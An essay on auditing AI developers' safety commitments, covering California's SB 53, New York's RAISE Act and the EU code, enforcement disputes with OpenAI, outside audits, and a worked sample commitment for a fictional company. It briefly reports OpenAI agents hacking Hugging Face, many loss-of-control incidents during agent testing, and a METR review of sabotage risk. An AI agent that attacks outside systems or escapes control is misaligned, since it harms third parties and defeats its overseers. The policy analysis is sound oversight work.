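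Delayed launches are strong evidence that safety work has influence, but they are hard to interpret. A company with no delays may have fixed its problems early or never looked for any. A company can also announce an unrealistic launch date and later take credit for missing it. If an auditor receives the launch calendar at the start of each quarter, along with dated records of safety findings, it becomes much harder for the company to invent a safety reason for a delay afterward. Outsiders had no such record when Anthropic delayed its training run in November 2026.

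A company could pass a security audit of its office network while leaving its model weights poorly protected. The chemical industry's experience with outside certification suggests that auditors should test the protection itself, not only the management system. They could, for example, hire specialists to try to steal a decoy file stored alongside the real weights. The company could then publish what the test covered and whether it passed, without the details that would help thieves.

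Gaming all five measures at once is much harder because the records have to agree. An auditor would have reason to question a company that reported 60 safety researchers who used almost no computing power, or a year of expensive testing with no findings.

### What the law now adds

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have focused on making companies disclose their safety policies and report serious incidents. None of the three has a law that sets a minimum for safety staff or spending.

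California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

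| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Safety framework and reports on new models | Safety framework | Framework and model reports go mainly to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
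| Position in late 2026 | In force | Signed, not yet in force | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Companies choose what to put in their SB 53 frameworks, so one that included a promise to triple its safety staff by a certain date would turn a voluntary statement into a legal duty. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and explain any important change. Stelling and colleagues recommend watching for such changes, because without a record of them outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

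Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Under the good-faith exemption, a company that had promised safety spending might escape punishment for reporting an inflated total if it used a loose but defensible definition of safety work.

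SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, even though it had opposed SB 53 before the law passed. Under such an extension, a company that is catching up would take on legal duties earlier, before it has a leading model on sale.

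Some of what companies do report stays confidential. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and a California bill exempts these summaries and incident reports from public records requests. State officials can therefore know much more than the public about whether a company is keeping a promise.

Employees are often the only people who can reveal a broken promise, as with the 20% pledge. According to Kahn, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this provision and that he had not known about it, and the company began to change its paperwork. The law firm ZwillGen explains that SB 53 now bars developers from silencing covered employees who reasonably believe that the company is endangering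 the public or breaking the law. Those employees are mainly staff whose jobs involve managing serious risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the company labeling ordinary projects as safety work might not be protected.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). A bipartisan proposal from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but bar states from regulating AI model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A catch-up commitment that relied only on SB 53 could lose its legal force before the company caught up.

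### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, but outsiders have at least twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported a dispute in February over the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged at least three violations that year.

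The September allegations concern a framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company published no such tiers for its next three major releases. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that a different framework remained the basis of its safety work. The Midas Project says that this other framework does not assess loss of control.

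No court or regulator has decided who is right. But the Midas Project could make its case from public documents because OpenAI had promised something specific. Nobody could have made a similar case about the 20% pledge.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used broader powers when he sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. He alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts use the same definition of an incident, OpenAI's public reports left out about two-thirds of them.

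In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of a million misled customers were a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A company that breaks a safety promise it advertised to customers could therefore face a penalty much larger than the SB 53 fine.

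Four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of having no realistic plan to prevent harm from their systems. This is much harder to prove than a missed spending target, because the court would have to judge the state of safety science instead of comparing actual spending with the amount promised.

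Regulators need technical staff to do even that. Bonta's office is building its own expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. New York's law creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which has long examined companies' private records.

### Outside audits

Most outside checks of AI companies still examine models, not budgets or staffing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Later that year, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticized parts of the argument. Anthropic had also given METR unpublished information, so the review showed that a company can share confidential material with an outsider and still allow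 public criticism.

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, went further and called for regular audits of leading companies' safety and security practices. It described four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time on a system and depend heavily on what the company shows them. At the highest, they have enough continuous access to detect deliberate deception. A check on a spending promise would need to fall between these two, because a company under pressure has a reason to make its numbers look better than they are.

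Lawmakers have been cautious about requiring outside audits. California's SB 53 does not require them, although companies must describe how they use outside evaluators. Another California bill, SB 813, would let approved private organizations certify AI developers and give certified companies some protection in lawsuits, but it did not pass in 2025. The EU code does ask signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions.

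An auditor also needs someone inside the company who is responsible for the answers. Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic described a similar role in detail, and the median company scored zero.

Another weakness is that an auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee may hesitate to fail it. Insurers could provide some independent pressure by charging careless companies more, as they do alongside peer reviews in the nuclear industry. But according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance may therefore work better for ordinary harms than for the largest ones.

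### A sample commitment

Imagine a company called Larkfield with 400 technical employees, 20 of whom work on safety. It compares itself with the leading companies using a public index that combines many tests into one score, like the one published by the research group Epoch AI. On January 1, 2027, the best models of the three leading companies average 147 points, and that average is rising by 2 points a month. Larkfield's best model scores 135, so the company is six months behind.

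Larkfield could make the following commitment. The numbers are illustrative, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

1. **Parity.** Larkfield reaches parity when its best model scores within 3 points of the three leaders' average at a quarterly reading. Models that it uses only internally count. So does any public claim that it has the world's best model.
2. **Fixed date.** If Larkfield has not reached parity by January 1, 2028, it will treat that date as the day it did.
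3. **Immediate duties.** From today, Larkfield will record training, use and incidents, protect its model weights to a named security standard, and let its head of safety stop any release. It will have 40 safety staff by July 1, 2027.
4. **Amount.** Starting three months after parity, and in every quarter for three years, safety staff will make up at least 15% of technical employees. Safety work will use at least 15% of chip-hours, adjusted for chip speed.
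5. **Safety work.** A project counts if its main purpose is to find, understand or reduce harm from AI. A project that serves safety and product performance equally counts for half.
6. **Testing.** Outside testers will have the finished model for 30 days before release. Any later change restarts the 30 days unless the auditor considers it minor.
7. **Auditor.** Larkfield will name an auditor now, pay it three years in advance, and give it access to payroll, usage logs and launch plans. The auditor will publish a pass or fail on each point every quarter.
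8. **Failure.** After a fail, Larkfield will release no new model until the auditor confirms that it has made up the shortfall.
9. **Changes.** Larkfield will put this commitment in its legally required safety framework and give 12 months' public notice before weakening it.

The immediate duties cover work that Larkfield cannot easily add later, or that costs too little to justify delay. They also give Larkfield a small team to build on once it reaches parity. The danger thresholds in its safety framework would apply throughout.

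The fixed date prevents the promise from lapsing. If Larkfield improves by 3 points a month, it will reach 162 by October 1, 2027, when the leaders average 165, and the new spending must begin in January 2028. If it improves by only 2 points a month, it will stay 12 points behind indefinitely, and under the fixed date the spending must begin in April 2028.

Larkfield might try to postpone parity by keeping its best model off the index. The auditor would therefore look for stronger models in the usage logs and run the index's tests on them. If the index's publisher changed its method, the auditor would keep using the 2027 version or choose a replacement.

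Suppose Larkfield reaches parity in October 2027, and the auditor examines the first quarter of 2028. Larkfield needs 60 safety staff and reports 64. The auditor compares the current duties of those 64 with payroll records from before the commitment and interviews them without their managers present. The auditor finds that ten have new titles but spend most of their time on product features. That leaves 54, or 13.5% of technical employees, so Larkfield fails this part.

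Larkfield also used 50 million chip-hours that quarter, so its promise required 7.5 million for safety. It reports 8 million. Checking every project would take too long, so the auditor draws a random sample of 200 of the reported safety chip-hours and traces each one to the project that used it. Of these, 24 (12%) went to ordinary product training, which suggests that the true safety total is about 7 million. Allowing for chance in the sample, the total is probably between 6.7 and 7.4 million, which is below the required 7.5 million.

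Finally, the auditor compares the fingerprints of the model outside testers received and the model customers are using. They match, and the dates are 33 days apart, so Larkfield passes on testing. But it cannot release another model until it has moved or hired six more people into real safety jobs and made up the missing computing time.

Delaying a release is a much stronger penalty than a fine based on the shortfall. At $3 per chip-hour, the missing half million hours would cost about $1.5 million, and Larkfield might willingly pay twice that to keep its engineers on the next product. A delay threatens what the company cares about most, which also makes the promise harder to keep. Larkfield's board could drop the whole commitment under enough pressure, but the notice period would give competitors, customers and regulators a year's warning.

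### Secrecy, cost and relabeled work

Companies could object that usage logs and launch plans are among their most valuable secrets, since a competitor could learn from them how large the next model will be and when it will appear. The auditor would therefore need strict confidentiality rules, and Larkfield would publish percentages instead of totals. For decades, American nuclear plants have let teams from other companies inspect them under similar restrictions. However, the public would have to trust an auditor whose evidence it cannot see. Publishing a separate result for each point, along with the number of safety incidents, would at least make it harder to hide a specific failure behind an overall pass.

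The audit should cost relatively little. Larkfield's computing would cost about $600 million a year at $3 per chip-hour, and a team of ten auditors might cost $4 million, less than 1% of that. The promised safety work costs far more, about $90 million a year for computing alone. A company that finds this too expensive should promise less rather than make a larger promise that nobody can check.

Waiting 30 days for outside tests is a more serious burden. In that time the leaders gain another 2 points, a sixth of Larkfield's original gap. Larkfield could recover some of the time, but probably not all of it, by preparing its marketing and customer support during the tests. The delay will hurt a company that is catching up more than it hurts the leaders, so that company has a good argument for asking them to wait as long.

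Commercial work relabeled as safety work is the hardest problem because some projects serve both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Counting such work at half weight is crude, but it gives the company less to gain from arguing over labels. The auditor could also ask who proposed a project and whether the safety team wanted it. Publishing a list of the types of work that counted would let outside researchers challenge doubtful cases.

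If the definition covered only research on catastrophic risks, Larkfield might move people away from everyday protections such as filters on an image generator. xAI's scandal over sexualized images began with a failure of such protections. The sample commitment therefore covers harm from AI in general.

Larkfield could still meet every target with poor work, since an auditor can count researchers much more easily than judge their work. The auditor should also ask what the safety work changed, such as whether it led the company to remove a feature or postpone a release. If Larkfield spent 15% of its computing power on safety for two years and could not name one such change, its safety work would probably be superficial.
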